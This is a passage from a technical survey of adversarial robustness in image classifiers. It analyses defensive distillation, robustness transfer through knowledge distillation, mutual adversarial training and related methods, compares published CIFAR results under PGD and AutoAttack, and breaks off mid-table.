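Training at temperature $T$ makes the logits grow, because it fits $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ to the labels and the network can reach the same loss as at temperature 1 by making its logits $T$ times larger. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and to 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

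Suppose such a network gives the logits 500, 200 and 0 to "car", "truck" and "carrot". At $T = 100$ the probability of "car" is 94.6%, as it was for the logits 5, 2 and 0 at $T = 1$. When the temperature returns to 1, the probability of "truck" is about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$. The computer rounds this to zero and the probability of "car" to one, so the gradient vanishes as Croce and Hein describe. But changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the logits, so the same images fool the network at every temperature.

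As first published, the attack that Papernot and colleagues used also followed the logits instead of the probabilities, and treated all changes in the logits as equally important, even for classes with negligible probability. Larger logits made this worse. Carlini and Wagner fixed both problems by dividing the logits by $T$ and following the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified how the attack selects pixels. Against a network distilled at $T = 100$, the attack's success rate on MNIST rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36 changed pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They note that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no indication that distillation helped.

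Carlini and Wagner returned to the defence in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Across the two papers, their attacks broke it whether the limit was on the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that simpler and older targeted attacks can also bypass it.

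### Clean-trained and robust teachers

Defensive distillation used clean-trained teachers. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, compared such teachers with robust ones on CIFAR-10. The students learned only from the teacher's soft labels on clean images, at temperature 30. The table gives clean and robust accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD at 8/255. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million weights, and the WideResNet has 46 million.

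| Teacher | Teacher's accuracies | Student | Student's accuracies | Student's survival share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean-trained | 94.75%, 0.0% | ResNet-18 | 94.92%, 0.0% | 0 |
| ResNet-18, clean-trained | 94.75%, 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53%, 0.0% | 0 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 76.54%, 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13%, 40.13% | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 76.54%, 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86%, 38.21% | 0.50 |
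| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92%, 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.60%, 21.69% | 0.25 |
| WideResNet, adversarially trained | 84.41%, 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49%, 5.46% | 0.06 |

The first student is slightly more accurate than its clean-trained teacher and equally vulnerable to adversarial attacks, so distillation gave it no protection. Of these experiments, this one is closest to original mutual learning, where all the networks train on clean images.

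By contrast, the MobileNetV2 student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 86% of its teacher's measured robust accuracy, and the ResNet-18 student reached 90%. A plausible explanation is that the soft labels carry information about the features the teacher uses. If a robust teacher gives a picture of a dog some probability of being a cat because of the dog's shape, a student can match that probability most easily by using shape too. This would fit the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on suitably filtered images produces a fairly robust network.

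More varied clean images also helped. The MobileNetV2's robust accuracy was 38.21% with random crops and flips, and 32.05% without them. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher increased the higher figure only to 38.33%.

Robustness failed to transfer on CIFAR-100. A robust WideResNet teacher had 59.90% clean and 28.36% robust accuracy, but the MobileNetV2 student distilled from it on clean images had only 25.54% clean and 1.30% robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues responded to such failures with adversarially robust distillation, which attacks the student during training.

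### A student that beats its robust teacher

The last student in the table has eight points more clean accuracy than its teacher but 40 points less robust accuracy. Its natural error is lower (7.5% against 15.6%), and its boundary error is higher (87.0% against 38.7%).

A student can beat a teacher whose predictions were its only targets, most likely because the teacher is much more accurate on the training images than on new ones. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, note that a highly accurate teacher's outputs closely resemble the true labels. If the WideResNet had fitted nearly all the training images, its soft labels for them would contain little besides the correct class, and matching them would amount to ordinary training. The student's clean accuracy fits this explanation, since Shao, Yi and colleagues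 (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, reached 91.82% with a MobileNetV2 trained on the true labels alone. The students of the robust ResNet-18, however, ended within half a point of their teacher's clean accuracy, so they probably copied many of its mistakes along with its robustness.

Goldblum and colleagues also varied how much the student learns from the true labels. With the robust ResNet-18 as the teacher and a MobileNetV2 as the student, they changed the weight $\alpha$ on the soft labels and gave the rest to the true labels:

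| Weight on soft labels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.86% | 38.21% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 82.93% | 28.36% | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 91.58% | 9.65% | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 92.34% | 7.96% | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 92.14% | 2.73% | 0.03 |

Giving 1% of the weight to the true labels raised clean accuracy by six points and lowered robust accuracy by ten. This is strong evidence against premise 3, because a single change to training moved the two accuracies in opposite directions. It also suggests that mutual learning on clean images is unlikely to produce robust models, because it gives the true labels and the peers equal weight. In this experiment, equal weights left almost no robustness even with a robust teacher, and ordinary peers are not robust.

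### Attacking at the training temperature

The failure of defensive distillation gives reason to suspect that the temperature of 30 inflated the positive results as well. Vaishnavi and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 students, a Euclidean budget of 1.0 and AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack also uses. They trained both teachers and students at temperature 30. Attacking the students at temperature 1, they found substantial robustness, similar to what Goldblum and colleagues had reported. At temperature 30, robust accuracy was only 20.89% for the student of a VGG11 (an older type of image network) and 2.83% for the student of a ResNet-18. A ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training reached 48.49%.

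The lower figures are correct for these students because an image that fools a network at one temperature fools it at every temperature. Vaishnavi and colleagues blame vanishing gradients and conclude that ordinary distillation is not a feasible way to transfer robustness.

That conclusion probably does not explain away the earlier result. If a student matches its teacher perfectly at temperature 30, then

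$$\mathrm{softmax}(z_s / 30) = \mathrm{softmax}(z_t / 30) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z_s = z_t + \text{constant},$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the two networks' logits. The student's logits are therefore inflated only if the teacher's are. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained their teachers at temperature 30, which inflates them, whereas Goldblum and colleagues appear to have used teachers with ordinary adversarial training.

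The results at other distillation temperatures also look unlike defensive distillation. The MobileNetV2's robust accuracy was 35.44% at temperature 1, 38.55% at 10 and 38.65% at 100. At temperature 1 there is no mismatch between training and attack, so a mismatch cannot explain the 35.44%. The students of the clean-trained teacher also learned at temperature 30, but PGD still reduced their accuracy to zero, which is further evidence against that explanation.

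Some of the transfer is therefore likely to be real, but 20-step PGD gives only a loose upper bound on its size. In *MixACM*, Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used stronger attacks on students of robust WideResNets. One CIFAR-10 student trained by ordinary distillation had 88.60% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 27.37% under FGSM, 0.12% under 20-step PGD and zero under AutoAttack. This result is not decisive, because the student may also have learned from the true labels. Awais and colleagues gave the soft labels a weight of 0.95 in their own method. If they used the same weight here, the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues would predict a large loss of robustness anyway. Running AutoAttack on a student that learned only from soft labels at temperature 1 would be a much better test.

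### Matching input gradients

Shao and colleagues give a simple reason why matching outputs is not enough. Two networks can give identical predictions on an image while their predictions change at different rates as the pixels change. An attacker exploits those rates of change, and ordinary distillation does not constrain them. They therefore add a third term to the usual distillation loss,

$$\lambda\, \big\| \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y, f_s(x)) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y, f_t(x)) \big\|_2,$$

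which penalises differences between the student's and the teacher's input gradients. The student still trains only on clean images.

They then offer a proof that the student is at least as robust as its teacher under two conditions. The student must be perfect, meaning that its whole training loss is zero on every image, and both networks must be linear throughout the perturbation budget. If the logits and all their gradients agree at $x$, linearity gives

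$$z_s(x + \delta) = z_s(x) + \nabla z_s(x)\,\delta = z_t(x) + \nabla z_t(x)\,\delta = z_t(x + \delta),$$

so the student withstands every perturbation that the teacher does.

The proof has a gap when there are more than two classes. It requires the student's $\nabla z_k$ to match the teacher's for every class $k$, but the extra term matches only the gradient of the loss, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k) \nabla z_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose both networks predict $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and the first class is correct. The loss gradient is then $-0.2\,\nabla z_1 + 0.1\,\nabla z_2 + 0.1\,\nabla z_3$. Adding a vector $v$ to the student's $\nabla z_2$ and subtracting it from $\nabla z_3$ leaves this sum unchanged, but a perturbation along $v$ then raises $z_2$ faster in the student than in the teacher, so the student could fail where the teacher does not.

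The conditions also conflict. A training loss of zero requires complete confidence in the correct class, which makes both loss gradients zero and leaves nothing to match.

Linearity is also unrealistic at the usual budget of 8/255. Shao and colleagues measured how far the loss can depart from its linear approximation within that budget. For a student trained with gradient matching, it was 4.9, about twenty times the student's clean loss. The proposition is therefore best read as motivation for the method, and evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

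On CIFAR-10, the teacher is a WideResNet trained with TRADES, and the true labels and soft labels have equal weight. The attack is 20-step PGD, and the last column gives the average difference from the teacher's input gradient.

| Network | Clean | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92% | 82.36% | 72.28% | 56.68% | – |
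| MobileNetV2, true labels only | 91.82% | 7.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.10 |
| MobileNetV2, distillation | 92.56% | 42.74% | 12.55% | 5.97% | 1.96 |
| MobileNetV2, distillation and gradient matching | 93.03% | 60.68% | 30.16% | 17.81% | 0.59 |

Ordinary distillation alone halved the gradient difference and gave considerable protection at 1/255. Gradient matching tripled robust accuracy at 8/255 without reducing clean accuracy, but the student remained 39 points behind its teacher.

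Some of the benefit may not come from transfer. On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues also used a clean-trained vision transformer as a teacher. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 0.003 (less than 1/255), the teacher's robust accuracy was 6.0%, while a ResNet-18 student trained to match its input gradients reached 25.0%. The student was more robust than the teacher, so it cannot have inherited all of its robustness. Perhaps the gradient-matching term mainly prevents large input gradients, which would help against small perturbations with many kinds of teacher. At 0.01, the same student's robust accuracy was only 0.7%.

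### Matching internal activations

Matching the teacher's internal activations has produced larger gains. In robust representation matching, Vaishnavi and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's activations in the layer just before the logits, as measured by cosine similarity, with a small weight on the true labels. Under the same Euclidean attack as before, a ResNet-50 student of a VGG11 reached 47.24% robust accuracy, compared with 20.89% for ordinary distillation. At 8/255 per pixel, ResNet-50 students of a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 reached 49.30% and 48.67% under AutoPGD. Standard adversarial training reached 48.38%, and its clean accuracy was five to nine points higher than the students'.

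MixACM matches activations at several depths. In a convolutional network, each layer produces a set of channels, and each channel responds to a particular pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The method takes the largest activation in each channel and collects these values into a vector $a$. At the end of each block of layers, it penalises

$$\left\| \frac{a_t}{\|a_t\|_2} - \frac{a_s}{\|a_s\|_2} \right\|_2^2,$$

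so the student has to copy which patterns the teacher detects most strongly, but not the overall scale. Awais and colleagues combine this with soft labels and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

Their results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 separate the contributions:

| Student's training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
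|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 89.38% | 0.21% | 0% |
| Activations only | 92.87% | 48.38% | – |
| Activations and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% | 47.38% |
| Activations, soft labels and mixup | 90.76% | 56.65% | 53.93% |
| TRADES, without a teacher | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |

AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by about as much for the full method as for TRADES, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. The student was trained without adversarial examples, yet it matched TRADES on robust accuracy and was almost six points more accurate on clean images. High clean accuracy is therefore compatible with robustness but does not produce it, since the student trained with ordinary distillation was only 1.4 points less accurate on clean images and had no robust accuracy.

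Activations probably work better than outputs because they are harder to imitate with different features. A student can match ten probabilities by relying on fragile patterns that the teacher ignores, especially when nearly all the probability is on the correct class. Matching hundreds of channels this way is much harder. Matching activations still doesn't guarantee robustness, because two networks can have the same activations on every training image and respond differently when those images are perturbed.

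Both methods also need a student with enough capacity. When a WideResNet taught a network 0.21% of its size, MixACM gave the student 66.65% clean accuracy but only 1.15% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training gave the same small network 67.11% clean and 38.85% robust accuracy. With representation matching, robust accuracy fell more gradually. Using a ResNet-50 teacher and a Euclidean budget of 1.0, it was 47.54% for another ResNet-50, 40.56% for a ResNet-18 and 23.74% for a VGG11.

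## Mutual learning among adversarially trained networks

Networks trained by mutual learning on clean images have no robustness to pass on to each other. Adversarial training gives them some, and several groups have combined the two methods. Learning from peers seems to make adversarially trained networks more robust, but the gain is much smaller under stronger attacks than under PGD. Little of the gain over ordinary adversarial training comes from better clean accuracy.

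### Mutual adversarial training

The most direct combination is the mutual adversarial training of Liu and colleagues, which starts with two untrained networks. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and attack each network separately with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Each image $x$ now has two perturbed versions, $x'_1$ and $x'_2$.
2. Let each network classify the version made against it, and compare the answer with the true label.
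3. Let each network also predict the class of the clean image. This prediction is the soft label for its peer.
4. Update both networks on the combined loss.

The first network's part of the loss is

$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)\, C\big(y, p_1(x'_1)\big) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_2(x) \,\|\, p_1(x'_1)\big),$$

where $C$ is a classification loss and $\alpha$ is the weight on the peer. The second network's part swaps the indices. The peer sees the clean image because a perturbed one could mislead it, and it would then teach its mistake to the other network.

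If $C$ were the cross-entropy and the peer's prediction were a fixed target, this would amount to adversarial training with the soft label $(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\, p_2(x)$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a peer that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 would produce a label of 0.82 for that class. The published algorithm, however, updates each network on the joint loss, so as written it also pulls a network's clean prediction towards its peer's prediction under attack. Original mutual learning did not have this effect, which may make the clean predictions less accurate.

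The classification loss also contains a margin term, which Liu and colleagues took from an earlier variant of adversarial training called MART:

$$C(y, p) = -\ln p_y - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k\Big).$$

The second part, the margin term, penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the two wrong classes have 0.4 and 0.1, the margin term is 0.51, compared with 0.29 if the wrong classes have 0.25 each. MART uses the same margin term and also pulls the prediction on the perturbed image towards a clean prediction, but that clean prediction comes from the network itself instead of a peer. This makes MART a better baseline than standard adversarial training for judging what the peer adds.

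### Clean and robust accuracy with robust peers

The table gives results for the first network in each pair, and the second was within about a point of it. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class, instead of increasing the cross-entropy loss. WRN-34-10 is a wide residual network much larger than ResNet-18.

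| Network and data | Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | Survival share under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 84.21% | 49.50% | 49.47% | 0.59 |
| | MART | 83.07% | 53.47% | 50.03% | 0.64 |
| | Mutual adversarial training | 81.22% | 57.17% | 51.54% | 0.70 |
| WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 60.76% | 25.74% | 26.49% | 0.42 |
| | MART | 58.48% | 33.07% | 29.85% | 0.57 |
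| | Mutual adversarial training | 62.28% | 33.64% | 31.35% | 0.54 |

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD was 7.7 points higher than with adversarial training, while clean accuracy was three points lower. Better clean generalisation therefore cannot explain the gain. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy rose from 59% to 70%. If it had stayed at 59%, the drop in clean accuracy would have lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

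Both clean and robust accuracy rose for the larger network on CIFAR-100, as expected under premise 3. But at the previous ratio of robust to clean accuracy, the clean gain of 1.5 points would have added only about 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and the actual gain was 7.9 points.

The gain in robust accuracy is smaller when measured against MART. On CIFAR-10, MART achieves about half of the ResNet-18's PGD gain. On CIFAR-100, it achieves almost all of the larger network's gain. Replacing it there with mutual adversarial training adds 3.8 points of clean accuracy but only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and the survival share falls slightly. In this case the peer seems to improve clean accuracy, and a little of that improvement survives the attack. The two methods also weight their loss terms differently, so the comparison does not exactly isolate the peer's effect.

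### How much of the gain is real

Liu and colleagues tested for two signs of gradient masking and found neither. The first ResNet-18 had 57.2% robust accuracy under PGD attacks computed on itself, lower than its 66.5% under FGSM and its 62.5% to 63.5% under PGD attacks computed on other networks. Those networks included its peer, whose adversarial examples transferred no better than those of independently trained networks. They conclude that the two peers learn different robust features instead of converging to one model.

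These checks rule out severe masking, but PGD could still overestimate robust accuracy by several points, and the C&W results suggest that it does. Under C&W, the ResNet-18's gain over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is only 2.1 points, compared with 7.7 under PGD. If both attacks used the same budget, as the description of the experiments suggests, the survival share can be no higher than 0.63. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's gain shrinks less, from 7.9 points to 4.9.

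A plausible reason for the difference is that PGD can split its perturbation among several wrong classes, while C&W targets only one. PGD maximizes the cross-entropy, whose gradient weights each wrong class by its predicted probability. When several wrong classes are about equally likely, PGD pushes toward all of them, although raising one would be enough to change the prediction. The margin term encourages the wrong classes to have similar probabilities, and soft labels may do the same.

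Liu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which would probably have lowered all of these figures further. Still, some improvement seems real, because the ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose against image changes that neither network was trained on, by 5.7 points for adversarially chosen fog and 5.4 points for elastic distortions.

### Simultaneous peers and fixed teachers

Liu and colleagues tested whether the networks need to learn at the same time by training one robust network, freezing it, and using it to teach a second. Robust accuracy was higher when both networks trained together. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a network that becomes more robust produces better soft labels, which improve the network teaching it. They also compared their method with Goldblum and colleagues' adversarially robust distillation, using a fixed teacher with the same architecture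 as the student. On CIFAR-10, the distilled ResNet-18 student had 49.57% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, about the same as adversarial training without a teacher. This second comparison is less informative because the methods differ in more than when the teacher is trained.

Robust accuracy generally rose with $\alpha$, the weight given to the peer, and then dropped rapidly when $\alpha$ became too high. The best values of $\alpha$ on held-out images were 0.6 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100. The drop makes sense because at $\alpha = 1$ neither network would learn from the true labels, and two networks that gave the same constant prediction for every image would have a loss of zero. A fixed teacher doesn't have this problem, since it has already learned from the labels.

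Peers can also specialise in different kinds of perturbation. Liu and colleagues trained one network against perturbations limited by the largest change to any pixel value, one against perturbations limited by Euclidean length, and one against perturbations limited by the sum of the absolute changes. A fourth network learned from all three. When it trained on the worst of the three attacks for each image, it had 84.5% clean accuracy and withstood every attack on 48.0% of the images, compared with 81.0% and 34.9% for the corresponding baseline without specialists. With a stronger baseline, which merges the three perturbation types into a single attack, the specialists raised clean accuracy from 81.1% to 84.2% but robust accuracy only from 47.0% to 47.7%. Robust accuracy would have risen by 1.8 points if the share of correctly classified images that withstood attack had stayed the same. The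 baseline models came from another research group, so differences in the training recipe may account for part of these gains.

### Self-distillation and robust overfitting

A second network may not be necessary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used earlier-trained copies of the same architecture as teachers. They suspected that networks overfit to the adversarial examples from early in training and adapt poorly to later ones. Their loss has three weighted terms, according to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*: ordinary adversarial training, distillation from a robust teacher and distillation from a clean-trained one. They combined this with stochastic weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights late in training,

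$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar\theta + \theta}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ counts the weight settings already in the average. The averaged network makes the final predictions.

Across five datasets and several forms of adversarial training, Chen and colleagues report gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy, with a better trade-off between the two than early stopping. The gains are mostly in clean accuracy, unlike those of mutual adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Wherever the survival share started above 0.55, it must have fallen, because at a constant share even the smallest clean gain would have added more than 2.03 points of robust accuracy.

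*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) replaces the separate teacher with a moving average of the network's own weights. The averaged network's softened predictions replace part of the one-hot label. At first the temperature is high, so the soft labels contain little information. As the averaged network improves, the method lowers the temperature and gives its predictions more weight. If the averaged network misclassifies an image, the method reduces that weight so that the correct class keeps the highest probability.

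They report AutoAttack results at both the best checkpoint and the end of training, which helps to separate better learning from less robust overfitting. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.52% | 48.81% | 43.19% | 5.62 points |
| With annealed self-distillation | 82.41% | 50.38% | 47.18% | 3.20 points |

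The gain is four points at the end of training but only 1.6 points between the best checkpoints, so more than half of the final gain comes from a smaller decline late in training. The remaining gain holds under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy, which is almost identical at the best checkpoints, does not explain it. This gain also shows that soft labels can improve robustness without any peers.

One reason may be that one-hot labels are inaccurate for perturbed images. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that adversarial training has noisy labels, and that distillation reduces robust overfitting by reducing this noise. An adversarial perturbation can make a picture of a dog somewhat more cat-like, but the label still gives "dog" all the probability. A network that keeps training can only fit such labels by memorising them. The paper's method automatically sets the temperature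 and the mixture of soft and one-hot labels to minimise the noise. On this account, distillation helps mainly by providing better targets, and any flattening of the loss is secondary.

### A peer that specialises in one student

Another limitation of fixed robust teachers is that they are trained on adversarial examples made against themselves, while adversarial distillation uses examples made against the student. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, found that a fixed teacher classified these examples less accurately as the student improved. They replaced it with a peer network that starts untrained and learns from adversarial examples made against the student.

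At each step, PGD searches for the perturbed image $x'$ that maximises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{peer}}(x) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(x')\big),$$

so the attack tries to push the student away from the peer's clean prediction. Both networks then train on the same $x'$. The peer learns from the true label and from the student's prediction. The student's loss has one term for the true label, one for the peer's prediction on $x'$, and one that keeps its own predictions on $x$ and $x'$ close together.

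With two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, the peer correctly classified 69.2% of the test images perturbed to fool the student, while a fixed robust teacher correctly classified 39.5% of those perturbed to fool its own student. The peer's clean accuracy was 75.6%, slightly higher than an ordinary network's, but its accuracy under attacks on itself was zero. The peer had learned to withstand one student's perturbations without becoming robust in general, so a peer can be useful in adversarial distillation without being robust itself.

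Jung and colleagues also retrained several other methods and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. One was collaborative adversarial training, in which robust peers train together and exchange adversarial examples. The table gives clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-18.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.21%, 46.79% | 57.30%, 21.84% | 46.25%, 17.80% |
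| Self-distillation with weight averaging | 83.99%, 50.12% | 58.84%, 25.83% | 50.47%, 20.01% |
| Collaborative adversarial training | 82.40%, 50.06% | 57.81%, 25.93% | 40.66%, 15.19% |
| PeerAiD | 85.01%, 52.57% | 59.35%, 27.33% | 55.19%, 21.67% |

Networks trained with robust peers gained three to four points over adversarial training on the CIFAR datasets, so peers can help under AutoAttack too. But Chen and colleagues' fixed teachers, combined with weight averaging, did equally well on CIFAR and much better on Tiny-ImageNet. This weakens the case that robust networks benefit specifically from learning simultaneously.

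PeerAiD improved both clean and robust accuracy in all three columns. If the survival share had stayed the same, the 0.8-point clean gain on CIFAR-10 would have added less than half a point of robust accuracy, but the actual robust gain was 5.8 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the nine-point clean gain would have accounted for 3.4 of the 3.9 points of robust gain. Clean and robust accuracy therefore rose almost in proportion on Tiny-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

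The same experiments show that PGD can be misleading when comparing these methods. On CIFAR-100, collaborative training reached 31.4% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and PeerAiD reached 29.7%, but under AutoAttack collaborative training reached only 25.9% and PeerAiD 27.3%. A two-point lead for mutual learning under PGD is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust.

Weight averaging explains part of PeerAiD's advantage. On Tiny-ImageNet, PeerAiD reached 20.00% robust accuracy without averaging and 21.67% with it, while averaging alone raised standard adversarial training from 17.80% to 19.46%. When both methods used averaging, PeerAiD still led by 2.2 points.

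It is less clear how much the student learns directly from the peer's soft labels. The supplement to *PeerAiD* gives the peer-matching term in the student's loss a weight of zero on both CIFAR datasets. If that is correct, the peer influences the student on those datasets only through the attack. But the supplement may have swapped the weights of the peer and true-label terms. For Tiny-ImageNet, it gives the true label a weight of 35 and the peer 0.035, while a command for the larger network in Jung and colleagues' released code lists the two numbers in the opposite order. If the supplement also swaps the weights for CIFAR, the student learns from the peer's soft labels and not from the true labels. An experiment that removed each term in turn would resolve this.

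*CARD* (2026) also adapts the teacher to the student, but it does so after a round of adversarial distillation instead of during joint training. It freezes the student and uses the student's feedback to refine the teacher. This feedback is more stable than feedback from a student that changes at every step.

### Mutual regularisation within one network

The name "mutual" can be misleading in the adversarial mutual regularisation of Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, because the method has only one network. It compares that network's predictions on two perturbed versions of the same image. One perturbation, $\delta_0$, is the starting point of the attack, which does not use the current gradient. The other, $\delta_1$, is the result of the attack. The method adds two KL terms with unequal weights to adversarial training:

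$$a\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x + \delta_1) \,\|\, p(x + \delta_0)\big) + b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x + \delta_0) \,\|\, p(x + \delta_1)\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, $a$ is 50 and $b$ is 20. A second version adds a third term that pulls the prediction under attack towards the clean prediction. The two KL directions resemble those in original mutual learning, but there is no second network. The method is closer to TRADES, which also makes one network's predictions agree across versions of an image.

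The gains under AutoAttack are small. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the baseline (a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared difference between the two predictions) had 81.58% clean and 49.51% robust accuracy. The two KL terms gave 81.43% and 49.73%, and the version with the clean prediction gave 80.08% and 49.86%. On CIFAR-100, the version with the clean prediction raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7. As with mutual adversarial training, the improvement was larger under PGD, at 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.35 under AutoAttack.

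For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two KL terms raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 0.4. They also prevented a late collapse in robust accuracy, which fell from 52.4% to 40.3% in the baseline. At 16/255, both versions did slightly worse than the baseline under AutoAttack, although Liu and Ojha claim better protection against stronger attacks.

### Flatness of the robust loss

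Liu and colleagues did not measure flatness, so their results do not show whether robust peers lead to flatter minima. The evidence from related methods is mainly pictures.

According to AI-SCHOLAR's summary, the method of Chen and colleagues produces a flatter loss. Their code repository puts this result under the heading "Flattening the rugged input space", which suggests that they varied the image rather than the weights. Liu and Ojha also plotted the loss while changing the image, along one random and one adversarial direction. A flat surface in such a plot indicates that the loss is stable when the image changes, but not that it has a flat minimum in the weights.

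Jung and colleagues plotted the loss of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 as they perturbed its weights along a random direction. The loss looked flatter for PeerAiD than for standard adversarial training and TRADES, but they give no numerical measure of flatness. PeerAiD also used weight averaging, which is itself a way to find flatter minima, and the plotted baselines apparently did not, so the plot doesn't establish that the peer caused the difference.

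The clearest measurement comes from *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, in which a ResNet-18 acts as its own teacher. Zhang, Gao and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the network's clean and adversarial predictions. To measure the flatness of the robust loss, they moved the weights along a random direction, scaled to the size of each filter, and recomputed the PGD attack at every point. At the end of training, the networks with the penalty had a flatter robust loss and a smaller gap between robust training and test accuracy than the network without it. At their best checkpoints, however, all the networks had relatively flat losses, so much of the difference in flatness appeared during robust overfitting. Early stopping might have avoided that difference without a teacher or a peer.

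## When a more accurate clean-trained network teaches a robust one

The peer in PeerAiD had high clean accuracy and no robustness to attacks on itself, yet it helped to train a robust student. An ordinary clean-trained network is also accurate but not robust, and its clean accuracy is usually far above that of an adversarially trained student. Cui, Liu and colleagues report in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* that a WRN-34-10 reaches a clean accuracy of 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 78.8% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, but only 86.8% and 60.9% with adversarial training. If premise 3 holds, a teacher that passes on some of this extra accuracy should also make the student more robust.

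In most of the experiments below, the student's clean accuracy rises. Its robust accuracy usually rises by less and sometimes falls, depending on the student, the baseline and how soft the teacher's labels are.

### Two views of a clean-trained teacher

Cui and colleagues think that a clean-trained network supplies better class boundaries. Such a network may mistake a dog for a cat because some dogs look like cats, whereas an adversarially trained network may confidently mistake the dog for a truck because an attacker can push an image towards any class. Copying the clean-trained network's predictions should teach the robust network which classes resemble each other.

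Chen and Lee's low-temperature distillation (2021) follows the same idea. As Zhou and Pei (2025) describe it in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, the student matches the clean-trained teacher's temperature-softened predictions on clean images, and on perturbed images it matches its own predictions for the originals.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, argue in their paper on mutual adversarial training that clean-trained and robust networks learn fundamentally different features, so training a robust network to align with a clean-trained one may make it less robust.

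### Learnable boundary guidance

The method of Cui and colleagues, usually shortened to LBGAT, trains a clean network and a robust network at the same time. Let $z_c(x)$ and $p_c(x)$ be the clean network's logits and probabilities for the original image, and $z_r(x')$ the robust network's logits for the perturbed version. The two networks minimise

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z_r(x'),\, z_c(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p_c(x)\big),$$

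where MSE is the mean squared difference. Only the clean network learns from the true labels. The squared term also updates the clean network, and Cui and colleagues expect this to move its boundaries to places that suit the robust network. The robust network trains only on perturbed images, but its clean accuracy should benefit too, because an image is normally easier to classify before the attack than after it. A variant adds the TRADES term, which pulls the robust network's predictions on $x$ and $x'$ together.

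The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10, with the weight on the TRADES term in brackets. The clean-trained teacher was a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the student.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Survival share | CIFAR-100 | Survival share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
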